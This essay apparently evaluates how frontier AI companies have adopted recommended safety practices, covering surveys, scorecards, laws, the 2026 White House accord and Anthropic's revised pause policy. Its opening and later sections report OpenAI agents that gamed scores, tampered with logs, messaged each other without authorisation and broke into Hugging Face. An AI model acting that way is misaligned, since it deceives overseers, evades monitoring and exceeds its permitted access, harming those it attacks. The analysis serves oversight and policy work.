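Two of the respondents' own suggestions look even better in hindsight. One was to evaluate models during training and be ready to stop any run that looks risky. The other was that AI systems working in a group should communicate in English and that labs should log their messages. The respondent who proposed this was thinking of smaller models that a company had deliberately combined, whereas OpenAI's agents had no permission to talk to each other. But the respondent saw in 2023 that people might need to read what AI systems were telling one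 another.

#### How the scorecards did

AI Lab Watch gave 21% of its weight to preventing scheming, especially in internal deployment, and OpenAI scored 2% in that category a year before the incident. Four of the other six companies had the same score, so the scores gave no reason to expect the incident at OpenAI in particular.

It is also debatable whether the agents were scheming. OpenAI attributes their behaviour to cheating for higher scores, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting each other's goals. None of these requires a model to hide long-term aims of its own, though tampering with logs comes close to working against safety measures. Stein-Perlman seems to have been right to give so much weight to controlling models inside the company, even if the models' motives differed from those he worried about most.

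The Index's performance was mixed. The institute named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment while the problem was already developing. An agent had left the first unauthorised message on 12 May, before the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Nobody outside the company could have known about the problem, and OpenAI's own leaders had not recognised it either.

The Index's reviewers identified a related weakness. OpenAI had disclosed that some outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the institute recommended assessing the risks of internal use earlier. But only one of the Index's 37 indicators is specifically about monitoring and controlling models in internal use, compared with three about whistleblowing. If reviewers weighted indicators equally within each domain, internal control would count for about 4% of the total and whistleblowing for 12.5%.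 That doesn't make whistleblowing overrated, since an employee who noticed the message board in May might have needed a way to get someone to listen.

The incident also suggests criteria that none of the lists included. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI concluded that difficult tasks without a safe exit had contributed to the behaviour. A standard for dangerous-capability evaluations could therefore cover whether a model can give up on a task and what happens if it does.

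Another possible criterion is access for investigators after an accident. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. None of the survey's 50 statements or the Index's 37 indicators covers this separately. Nearly every respondent supported outside audits before release, but an auditor working before an accident doesn't know which records will matter.

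### Did the experts really rank containment low?

Respondents rated how strongly they agreed with each practice, not how important it was, so a low rank doesn't mean they thought a practice unimportant. Forty-one of the 51 respondents agreed that labs should contain dangerous models, 27 of them strongly. Containment ranked 33rd because other statements attracted even more agreement. If five people had answered "strongly" instead of "somewhat", its average would have risen from 1.33 to 1.44 and it would have ranked 22nd.

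People can easily agree more strongly on a less important practice than on a more important one. Almost everyone would agree that a laboratory should have a fire extinguisher, and fewer would agree that it should move out of the city centre, but for some laboratories the location matters far more. Respondents may also have given lower ratings for reasons unrelated to the danger. The containment statement gave complete isolation from networks as an example, which some might have found excessive. The statement on internal deployment could be read as requiring a formal risk assessment every time engineers try a new coding assistant. Lab staff rated that statement higher on average (1.10) than other respondents did (0.83), so opposition from the labs doesn't explain its low rating, though the comparison includes only 32 people.

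It would also be unfair to judge answers from spring 2023 by what models could do in 2026. Respondents who thought containment would become essential in a few years had no way to say so.

The reply is a better defense of the respondents than of how people use the results. Schuett and colleagues suggested that American regulators could use the findings to "prioritize different policy interventions". A regulator who followed the list in order would address 32 other practices before containment. Stein-Perlman, by contrast, said he weighted his categories partly by their current importance, so his 21% is a claim about priorities, and events can be evidence for or against it.

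A future survey could measure importance directly by asking respondents to divide 100 points among the practices, or to name the five a company should carry out first. An expert who agreed with all fifty would then have to decide whether containment should come before outside audits.

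## Which recommended practices have companies adopted?

Almost every expert may support a practice that no company follows. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett and colleagues compared many of the 50 statements with what labs had made public by spring 2023. The three leading labs were already working on dangerous-capability evaluations, but only OpenAI seemed to have announced plans for third-party audits or to be running a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. They found no public statements about to what extent labs reported incidents, and no sign of board risk committees or similar structures.

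### Ten practices at five companies

Much of the recent evidence comes from the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 Index. The institute read the companies' reports on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark and xAI's Grok 4.1. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

All five companies have since made new promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that they and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83* lists its four commitments: monitor models during training and deployment, have an internal team oversee that monitoring, have an outside party assess it, and send the reports to an independent board committee. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories agreed in December to form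 the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They will "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027.

In the table, "done" means that public evidence shows the company following the practice for the model assessed. "Partly done" means that the company follows a weaker version, and "promised" means that it has committed to the practice but has not yet shown that it keeps the commitment. "Absent" would mean that assessors found neither the practice nor a promise, and "unknown" would mean that the evidence is inconclusive. The number after each practice is its rank among the 50 statements in 2023.

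| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations (2) | Done | Done | Done | Done | Partly done | Future of Life Institute |
| Third-party model audits (3) | Partly done | Partly done | Partly done | Partly done | Unknown | Future of Life Institute |
| Incident reporting (10) | Unknown | Partly done | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Future of Life Institute |
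| Published risk assessments (22) | Done | Done | Done | Done | Partly done | Future of Life Institute |
| Board risk committee or chief risk officer (26, 27) | Partly done | Done | Promised | Promised | Promised | Future of Life Institute for Anthropic; SaferAI's 2025 ratings for OpenAI; CNA for the promises |
| Customer screening (30) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No indicator in the Index |
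| Internal audit team (36) | Promised | Promised | Promised | Promised | Promised | CNA |
| No open release without evidence of safety (37) | Done | Done | Done | Promised | Promised | Flagship weights not published (first three); written policies compared by METR (Meta, xAI) |
| Risk assessment before internal use (45) | Unknown | Partly done | Promised | Partly done | Unknown | Future of Life Institute |
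| Notice to governments before release (46) | Partly done | Done | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Future of Life Institute |

The accord is the only reason no entry is "absent". In June, the Index's reviewers found no internal or external audit mechanism at Google DeepMind, no board power over deployment decisions in Meta's framework, and no advisory, audit or oversight body at xAI.

#### Testing and publishing

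Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all tested their models for biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks and the ability to automate AI research, and published their conclusions. Meta, for example, reported that Muse Spark without safeguards met the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological harm, and that safeguards reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". The 2023 statement recommended this kind of justification for accepting the remaining risk. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3.1 Pro gives less detail and refers readers to an earlier model's report for the rest.

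xAI published test results for Grok 4.1 but none on automating AI research, and it didn't assign the model to a risk level. Readers therefore can't tell which safeguards the results should have triggered.

Companies can also drop a practice. In a *human uplift trial*, some people attempt a task with a model's help and others attempt it without, which can show more about how dangerous the model is than a written test can. Anthropic ran such trials on Claude Opus 4.6 but not on Opus 4.7. OpenAI has not mentioned a randomised trial since its report on GPT-5. An outside laboratory ran a trial in which novices did laboratory work with help from models including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a control group had only the internet. None of the nine companies in the Index ran a human uplift trial on the flagship model the institute assessed.

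#### Outside testers are not quite auditors

Four of the five companies let outsiders test their models before release, a large change since 2023. Five organisations tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which are both government bodies. Meta named eight outside firms and research groups as testers, and Anthropic named only the UK institute.

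A full audit would go further and check whether the company's own tests were accurate and rigorous, and whether its conclusions followed from them. The Index has a separate indicator for this kind of review, and the entry for all nine companies is "Not Mentioned".

The testers also work under limits. At OpenAI and Google DeepMind, testers' longest continuous access was between two and three weeks. OpenAI restricts what testers may publish about the period before release and has the final say over which of their findings go into its report. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary of the findings. Both companies pay outside testers and say payment doesn't depend on the results, though some of OpenAI's testers decline the money. Readers usually learn what outside testers found from the company being tested, though these arrangements don't show that any result was wrong.

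#### Internal use and notice to governments

Outside testers finished examining OpenAI's model only after broad internal use. According to Meta's entry in the Index, outside testers finished examining Muse Spark before broad internal use, but this contradicts the Index's summary, which lists OpenAI as the only company to disclose the order. Google DeepMind has added internal deployment to its framework, but neither it nor Anthropic specified when the outside tests took place. Outside tests are only one form of risk assessment, so a company might have assessed the risks itself before its engineers began using the model.

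Telling a government before releasing a model ranked 46th in 2023, but OpenAI evidently does it, since government bodies in two countries had early access to its model. By the same reasoning, Anthropic tells the UK government. Neither company had to send a formal notice, because an invitation to test the model was enough to inform the government.

#### What the public record doesn't settle

Customer screening is unknown for all five companies, partly because nobody now scores it. Stein-Perlman gave credit for it in 2024, but it is not one of the Index's 37 indicators. OpenAI listed it among its safety best practices in 2023. The Index's introduction says companies judged some 2026 models, including Anthropic's Mythos, too consequential to release without strong restrictions. A company that restricts a model must choose who gets access, but this doesn't show how it screens customers for its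 ordinary products.

Incident reporting is also difficult to verify, because a near miss that a company never reports may leave no public trace. OpenAI gets "partly done" because it publishes reports on misuse but had no written requirement to notify outside bodies.

### What the companies' policies have in common

METR compared the written safety frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025 and counted how many contained each of nine elements.

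| Element | Policies containing it | Missing from (of the five companies) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | None |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | None |
| When and how often to evaluate | 9 | xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | xAI |
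| Drawing out a model's full capabilities in tests | 7 | xAI |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 have all nine. Their policies also cover similar threats, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Judged only by their headings, these policies have converged a great deal since September 2023, when the first company adopted one.

The counts record only whether a policy includes an element. METR credits xAI with accountability, while the Index's reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because nobody has a defined authority to act on them. Both assessments can be right, since METR counts stated intentions and the reviewers asked whether anyone could enforce them. METR also warns that the policies differ substantially. NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use, and xAI and Magic rely more than most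 on numerical benchmarks.

A company can also do more than its written policy says. xAI's framework lacks the element on drawing out a model's full capabilities, but the company tested a version of Grok 4.1 without safeguards, which is one way to do that. Meta's policy includes the element. When Meta tested Muse Spark on one set of cybersecurity challenges, for example, it counted up to 30 attempts per task and let the model submit as many as 100 answers.

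METR's counts describe company policies as of late 2025, and some are already out of date. Anthropic has replaced the version METR read, and Axios reported that all four companies with conditions for halting development have since weakened or dropped their pause commitments. A new count might still include a company whose conditions for halting are now much weaker, because its policy would still contain them.

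### What the law now requires

Companies chose to write these frameworks, but several laws now require something similar. The table matches each rule, including the voluntary ones, to the closest statements in the 2023 survey.

| Rule | From when | What it asks of the largest developers | Closest 2023 statements (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Enforceable from 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones | Evaluate models, reduce risks and report serious incidents; under the Code, bring in outside evaluators | Dangerous-capability evaluations (2), third-party model audits (3), incident reporting (10) |
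| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk assessment summaries with new models; report incidents | Pre-deployment risk assessment (1), incident reporting (10), published risk assessments (22) |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish similar summaries | Pre-deployment risk assessment (1), published risk assessments (22) |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Publish similar summaries; hire an outside auditor every year | Published risk assessments (22), published results of outside scrutiny (24), governance audits (31) |
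| US order on pre-release scrutiny (voluntary) | June 2026 | Let the government examine models before public release | Notice to governments (46) |
| White House accord (voluntary) | September 2026 | Monitor models; have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Monitoring (6), board risk committee (26), governance audits (31), internal audit (36) |

The EU's Code is the most demanding on outside testing. Companies should give evaluators enough time, computing power and staff support. Evaluators may also need access to a model's internal calculations and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code also requires companies to set measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The Index's reviewers found that companies' risk thresholds are still rarely quantitative, so companies may have to rewrite this part of their policies the most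 to meet the Code.

The American state laws rely more on disclosure. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model. It must also disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved, but a company that used none can satisfy that clause by saying so. The corresponding sections of the New York and Illinois laws have the same requirement. The Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025* reported the signing of New York's law in December 2025, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027.

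Illinois goes furthest of the three by requiring an audit. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must provide the documents the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the law. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with its obligations. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

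The audit required in Illinois is closer to the governance audit, which ranked 31st, than to the practice that 98% of experts supported in 2023. An auditor checks once a year whether a company has met its framework obligations, but need not examine any model before its release. A company could release three models between audits, and it could pass every audit if its framework demands little. The law still fills a gap, because until now hardly anyone outside the companies has been able to check whether they follow their own rules.

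### The White House accord

Without the accord, the table would have several "absent" entries under governance. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes four layers of control but no formal enforcement mechanism. The board committee is supposed to review the internal and outside audit reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

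The Center for AI Safety says the promises don't appear to go much further than the companies' earlier commitments. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI had recently said they would give embedded outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The Center's assessment seems right for those two companies but too harsh for the others. A board committee that reviews audits would be new at xAI, and an outside auditor would be new at Google DeepMind.

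Even so, the accord's internal team falls short of the one in the 2023 survey. Under the survey statement, an internal audit team must be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. Under the accord, the same team verifies that the controls work and fixes them when they don't. Companies usually separate these two jobs so that auditors don't have to assess their own repairs. The accord partly makes up for this by adding an outside auditor.

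The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The antitrust worries participants raised at the 2023 workshop were realistic, since a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to reduce the quality of their products and slow their improvement. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the promise of regular meetings could be the most important part of the accord if it serves as permission for companies to discuss safety.

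### Did surveys and scorecards cause any of this?

Schuett and colleagues hoped companies would use their survey results to find practices they were missing, and regulators would use them to write rules. Companies have adopted many of the practices since 2023, but that doesn't show they did so because of the survey or the scorecards.

#### Evidence from the survey

The table offers little evidence that expert endorsement drove adoption. Four companies publish risk assessments, which ranked 22nd in strength of expert endorsement, but none has a full third-party audit, which ranked third. The second-ranked practice has spread, but three labs were already working on it before the survey.

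Safety frameworks have a clearer origin. METR says it introduced the idea in 2023 and that the first company tried it that September, a few months after the survey. The survey's 50 statements cover parts of such a framework, including evaluations and pausing, but METR's account explains the adoption of frameworks more directly. The legal provisions quoted by METR and the Future of Life Institute don't mention the survey or any scorecard, and neither do the law firms' summaries of the accord. This is weak evidence that the survey and scorecards had no influence, since laws rarely name the research behind them and officials may have read the paper without citing it.

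The survey may also have influenced companies indirectly, in ways that are hard to trace, because SaferAI drew on many of the practices in the survey, and the Index drew on them through SaferAI.

#### Evidence from the scorecards

The best evidence for the Index's influence concerns disclosure. Cumming presented it as a first that five companies answered the winter 2025 survey, and five also answered in summer 2026. At least one of those five must have been new since the winter, because xAI, which had answered in earlier editions, did not answer in 2026.

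The companies that answered the survey gave the public information it might not otherwise have had. OpenAI disclosed when its outside tests took place. Google DeepMind and Meta had not published a whistleblowing policy, but the institute says they disclosed some details through the survey or related documents. In these cases a scorecard directly helped to produce information, though disclosing a practice does not necessarily improve it.

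Even gains in disclosure may not last. Researchers at Stanford and three other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much companies publish about their models. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026).

That drop exaggerates the decline among returning companies if the new entrants scored badly. The 2025 edition added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and xAI scored 14. If ten returning companies averaged 46 and three new ones averaged 20 (invented figures), the overall average would be (10 × 46 + 3 × 20) / 13 = 40, although the returning companies had lost 12 points rather than 18. The researchers also changed some of the criteria, so the fall doesn't directly measure a loss of transparency. It is still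 some evidence against the hope that repeated scoring steadily raises scores.

Meta is the most promising case of a company that improved after a bad grade. It rose from sixth to fourth in the 2026 Index after publishing a more detailed framework and a long report on Muse Spark. The grade may have helped, but two other explanations fit at least as well. The institute says that Meta's attitude changed after a leadership reshuffle, and that five companies, including Meta, updated their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

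A comparison with a company outside the Index also suggests that the Index has a limited effect. Microsoft is not in the Index, but its framework has all nine of METR's elements, while xAI has been in every edition and its framework has six. Two companies are too few to settle the question, and SaferAI and AI Lab Watch did score Microsoft.

#### Rival explanations

International commitments probably did more than letter grades to spread written frameworks, because they gave companies a specific document to produce. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three policies. By December 2025 there were twelve, but eight of the twenty signatories had still published nothing that METR counted.

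Law has the advantage that companies must respond to it. It also influences the scorecards, since the institute now gives its reviewers the relevant sections of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as background. Exame reports that companies that signed the EU's Code tend to score slightly higher on transparency. The Code may have made them more open, or companies that were already open may have found it easier to sign.

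Incidents best explain why companies signed the accord. The signatories agreed in December to announce controls ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which closely describes what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face in July. Baker Botts reports that pressure from some federal agencies had increased after this and other breaches, and that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an investigation into several AI companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) links the June order to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. Experts had recommended board committees and outside audits more than three years earlier, but the companies agreed to them within three months of the break-in.

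Commercial demand can explain some practices but not others, as bug bounties show. All five companies now have a bug bounty programme. xAI's covers ordinary security flaws, such as exposed data, and explicitly excludes the behaviour of its models. Any business customer would care about such flaws. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a general method of getting past its biological safeguards, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for one. Few customers would choose a chatbot because its developer makes such payments, so the companies' concern about misuse, or their wish to be seen as careful, probably explains these programmes better.

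These causes can also work together. Legislators and officials who need rules quickly after an incident have reason to use ideas that specialists have already worked out. The surveys and scorecards may have helped by making audits and board committees familiar before anyone was ready to demand them. A researcher could test this by asking the people who drafted the accord and the state laws what they had read.

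## Are the unmet recommendations infeasible, or only costly?

A company that hasn't adopted a recommended practice may say that nobody knows how to do it, that it costs too much, or that it would achieve nothing unless competitors did the same. These claims need different evidence. A company could choose to adopt a practice it now considers too expensive, but not one it doesn't know how to carry out. The table separates four cases and gives an example of each.

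| Case | Example | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| A company already does it | A chief risk officer | Other companies copy it |
| One company could do it alone, at a cost | Outside audits | A company accepts some delay and criticism |
| A company could bear it only if rivals or the law did likewise | A long pause in development | Companies reach an agreement, or a government passes a law |
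| Nobody knows how to do it | Reliable prevention of scheming | Researchers solve the problem |

### What experts say about feasibility

At the workshop that accompanied the 2023 survey, the organisers asked the 21 participants what was holding best practices back. According to *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, one participant suggested separating obstacles to working out what the best practices are from obstacles to spreading them. The first group included the lack of criteria for a good audit, disagreement about definitions, and the speed at which the field changes. The second group had four members:

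- Collective action: a lab might give up profit for safety only if the other labs did too.
- Racing: a lab may believe that if it doesn't get there first, someone less responsible will.
- Antitrust: competition law may forbid some kinds of cooperation between labs.
- Liability: if a lab finds a risk and discloses it, people who sue the lab can use the disclosure as evidence.

The first three concern other companies. The fourth, liability, discourages even a company with no competitors from looking for problems and writing them down. None of the four makes a practice technically impossible. The paper doesn't report how many participants agreed with each point.

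Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked experts directly about feasibility in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. They approached 303 experts, of whom 76 completed the survey. The respondents specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. They rated whether each of 27 measures would reduce four "systemic risks", the AI Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable general-purpose models: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and CBRN risks. They could also mark a measure "not feasible" if the science or technology was too immature for anyone to implement it robustly.

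No measure got that mark from more than 9% of respondents. The table shows the eight measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend as priorities. The middle column gives the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks.

| Measure | Agreed that it would reduce the risk | Technically feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70–91% | 98% |
| Risk assessments before deployment | 70–86% | 99% |
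| Third-party model audits before deployment | 62–87% | 98% |
| Outside assessment of a company's testing | 63–83% | 97% |
| Whistleblower protections | 66–75% | 99% |
| Risk committees, risk officers and internal audit | 59–79% | 99% |
| Danger thresholds set by a third party, with an immediate halt | 51–78% | 97% |
| Filters on what goes into and comes out of a model | 51–84% | 98% |

The experts evidently saw few technical obstacles, but their answers are weak evidence of whether a company could afford the measures. Respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator supervised them. A legal duty on every company removes most of the collective action problem. Uuk and colleagues also left out cost, and warn that someone who thinks a measure would work doesn't necessarily want companies to adopt it. Nearly all the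 experts thought an immediate halt was feasible, which is true but not very informative, since any company can switch off a training run.

The feasibility figures are also weaker evidence than they look. They appear to count everyone who didn't choose "not feasible", which could include people with no opinion. Only 24 respondents commented on feasibility, and some were much more sceptical, doubting that anyone can forecast a model's risks before training it or reliably remove dangerous knowledge afterwards. Customer screening got the most "not feasible" marks, although banks routinely screen customers, so some respondents may have been thinking of cost or privacy instead of technical maturity. Only about six of the 76 respondents worked in industry, where people know most about what these measures involve.

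In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) came closer to estimating what progress would cost. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 of them rated at least one. An area was "important" if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. It was "tractable" if an extra $10 million over two years would produce significant, measurable progress.

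Survey respondents rated eight areas as important but not tractable. All concern either security engineering, such as access control and the protection of keys to model weights, or a deep understanding of how models work inside. By contrast, tests for deception and scheming, which the survey grouped with situational awareness and persuasion, scored 4.75 out of 5 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. Only four people rated that area, however, and making progress on a test is much easier than finding a method that reliably prevents the behaviour. $10 million is also a small sum for a frontier company. Stein-Perlman's suggested ceiling for setting up extreme security was a thousand times as much, so a low tractability rating doesn't show that a company couldn't achieve the result by spending more.

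A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), drew on 272 experts, but it covered which risks deserve priority, not which measures are feasible. None of these surveys separated measures a company could take alone from those it could take only if its rivals joined in.

### One recommendation in each case

Of the unmet recommendations, appointing a chief risk officer is the easiest to classify as feasible, because one company has something close to it. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic had documented a position similar to an executive risk officer, and the median score on that criterion was 0%. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the company's safety framework. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes the officer as involved in decisions across the company that could weaken its protections against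 misuse. Karnofsky is an Anthropic employee who advises this officer and led the rewriting of the policy.

The officer's salary hardly matters to companies of this size. The larger cost comes when the officer delays a profitable product, and a company could avoid it by appointing someone with no power to delay products. That would be a weak version of the practice, but it wouldn't make the strong version infeasible. In its summer 2026 Index, the Future of Life Institute recommended that Google DeepMind establish such a role. DeepMind probably wouldn't need a technical discovery or an agreement with competitors first.

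Outside audits are more expensive, but one company could still commission them alone. Most of the leading American companies already allow some outside testing, but they lack independent review of their own tests and conclusions. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on GovAI's blog, Anthropic argues that broad external review isn't yet feasible because no well-established organisations do it. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to work with them. Their reply is convincing, because inexperienced auditors would make the first audits worse but wouldn't prevent them. A company would lose some weeks, staff time and control over what the public learns, and it might create evidence for a lawsuit. These are serious drawbacks, but a company near the front of the race could accept them without dropping out.

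The longer a company pauses while its competitors keep going, the more ground it loses. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If it stops for two weeks, it keeps most of its lead. If it stops for two years and the rival continues at the same speed, it ends up 21 months behind. The company might accept that, but the most advanced models would then come from companies that hadn't stopped, and the public might be no safer. An agreement or law that covered the rivals would address both problems.

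Nobody knows how to reliably prevent scheming. Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped", and that companies typically described open research directions instead of measures they could apply. Karnofsky writes that some of the main risks may not appear until AI systems are highly advanced, which makes them hard to study beforehand. A company can pay for more research but can't promise that it will succeed by a certain date.

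Even without a reliable solution to the larger problem, a company can monitor its models' internal use and limit what the models can access. The nine people who rated the monitoring of AI agents for O'Brien and colleagues considered it both important and tractable. The lack of a reliable solution therefore doesn't excuse a company that neglects these precautions.

Security against intelligence agencies is the hardest recommendation to classify as infeasible or only costly. The 2023 respondents gave it a mean rating of 1.4. RAND, a research organisation, has defined a level of security that would protect against top-priority attacks by the most capable institutions. Anthropic (2026) quotes RAND's judgement that this is "currently not possible" and "will likely require assistance from the national security community". RAND's next level down is meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing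 model weights. Anthropic's leaders see a reasonable probability that within about two years its models will be capable enough to need protection from state-backed attackers. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the use of models so severely that the effect would be similar.

If he is right, the demand belongs in the same category as the long pause, because a company could meet it only by letting its rivals overtake it. Meeting it also requires a government's help, which no agreement among companies can supply. It might be merely expensive to meet the demand in ten years instead of two.

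### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

Pausing had strong support in the 2023 survey, with a mean of 1.6 out of 2. That September, Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework. According to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the framework "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind.

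Many people thought this was unconditional, but it had an exception. Williams and Freund trace the exception to a footnote about an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy had a broader exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

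Version 3.0, published in February 2026, no longer includes the language about pausing. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets non-binding goals, and public Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models every three to six months.

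#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic says its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A company that paused on this evidence would struggle to persuade others to pause.

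Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but political priorities shifted to competitiveness and growth. It doubts that it could meet the strictest requirements alone. It could have defined them so that they were easy to meet, but says this would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

Karnofsky also argues that if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy would have required a very damaging slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that no model had crossed one, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. He also argues that goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The old policy pushed many teams to work together on filters against misuse for biological weapons, and they succeeded at what Anthropic calls a reasonable cost. The goals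 for the next levels were too remote to create much urgency.

He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides would both gain from holding back but each does better by cheating. He argues that some companies close behind the leaders would see one company's pause as an opportunity. But that would also be true in a prisoner's dilemma. The comparison fails only if those companies would rather have everybody race than have everybody stop. In that case a law would have to make them pause, whereas rivals who would welcome a mutual pause might sign an agreement with reliable checks.

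#### The critics' answers

Much of the criticism concerns trust. One reader of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions relying on the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected large revisions, that his earlier writing discussed exceptions, and that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also treats the change as a matter of trust, and notes that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

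Williams and Freund worry about losing the signal that a pause would send. If a leading company stopped work, governments and rivals would have a reason to take the danger seriously. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies releasing the model anyway wouldn't have the same effect. Karnofsky thinks that if the evidence were ambiguous, a pause would mostly look like a false alarm. Both predictions are plausible, and no company has tested them with a long pause.

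Other critics think the political climate can be changed. One LessWrong commenter said that Anthropic could help create the political will by saying loudly that a pause is possible and desirable. Williams and Freund likewise think Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation. A defender answered that Anthropic already does this by publishing risks and inviting outside reviewers.

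The argument about incentives is a good reason to change the old arrangement, but it doesn't clearly justify removing the pause. A company that would suffer from declaring a threshold crossed shouldn't be the one that decides whether it has been. Someone else could decide instead. Under one measure in Uuk and colleagues' survey, a third party sets the thresholds and a breach brings an immediate halt. But an outside body would face the same ambiguous tests and could badly damage a company by mistake. Anthropic might reasonably refuse to accept that risk if its rivals don't accept it too.

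Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive. They compare three options: keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time comes, or drop it openly and publish more. They prefer the last, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They still think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

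The Future of Life Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse the change. It says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided their pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share those concerns. Those views may explain some of the severity of the criticism, but the wording of the policies did change.

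### What the pauses of 2026 show

Within about six months of Anthropic's revision, both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing to deploy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

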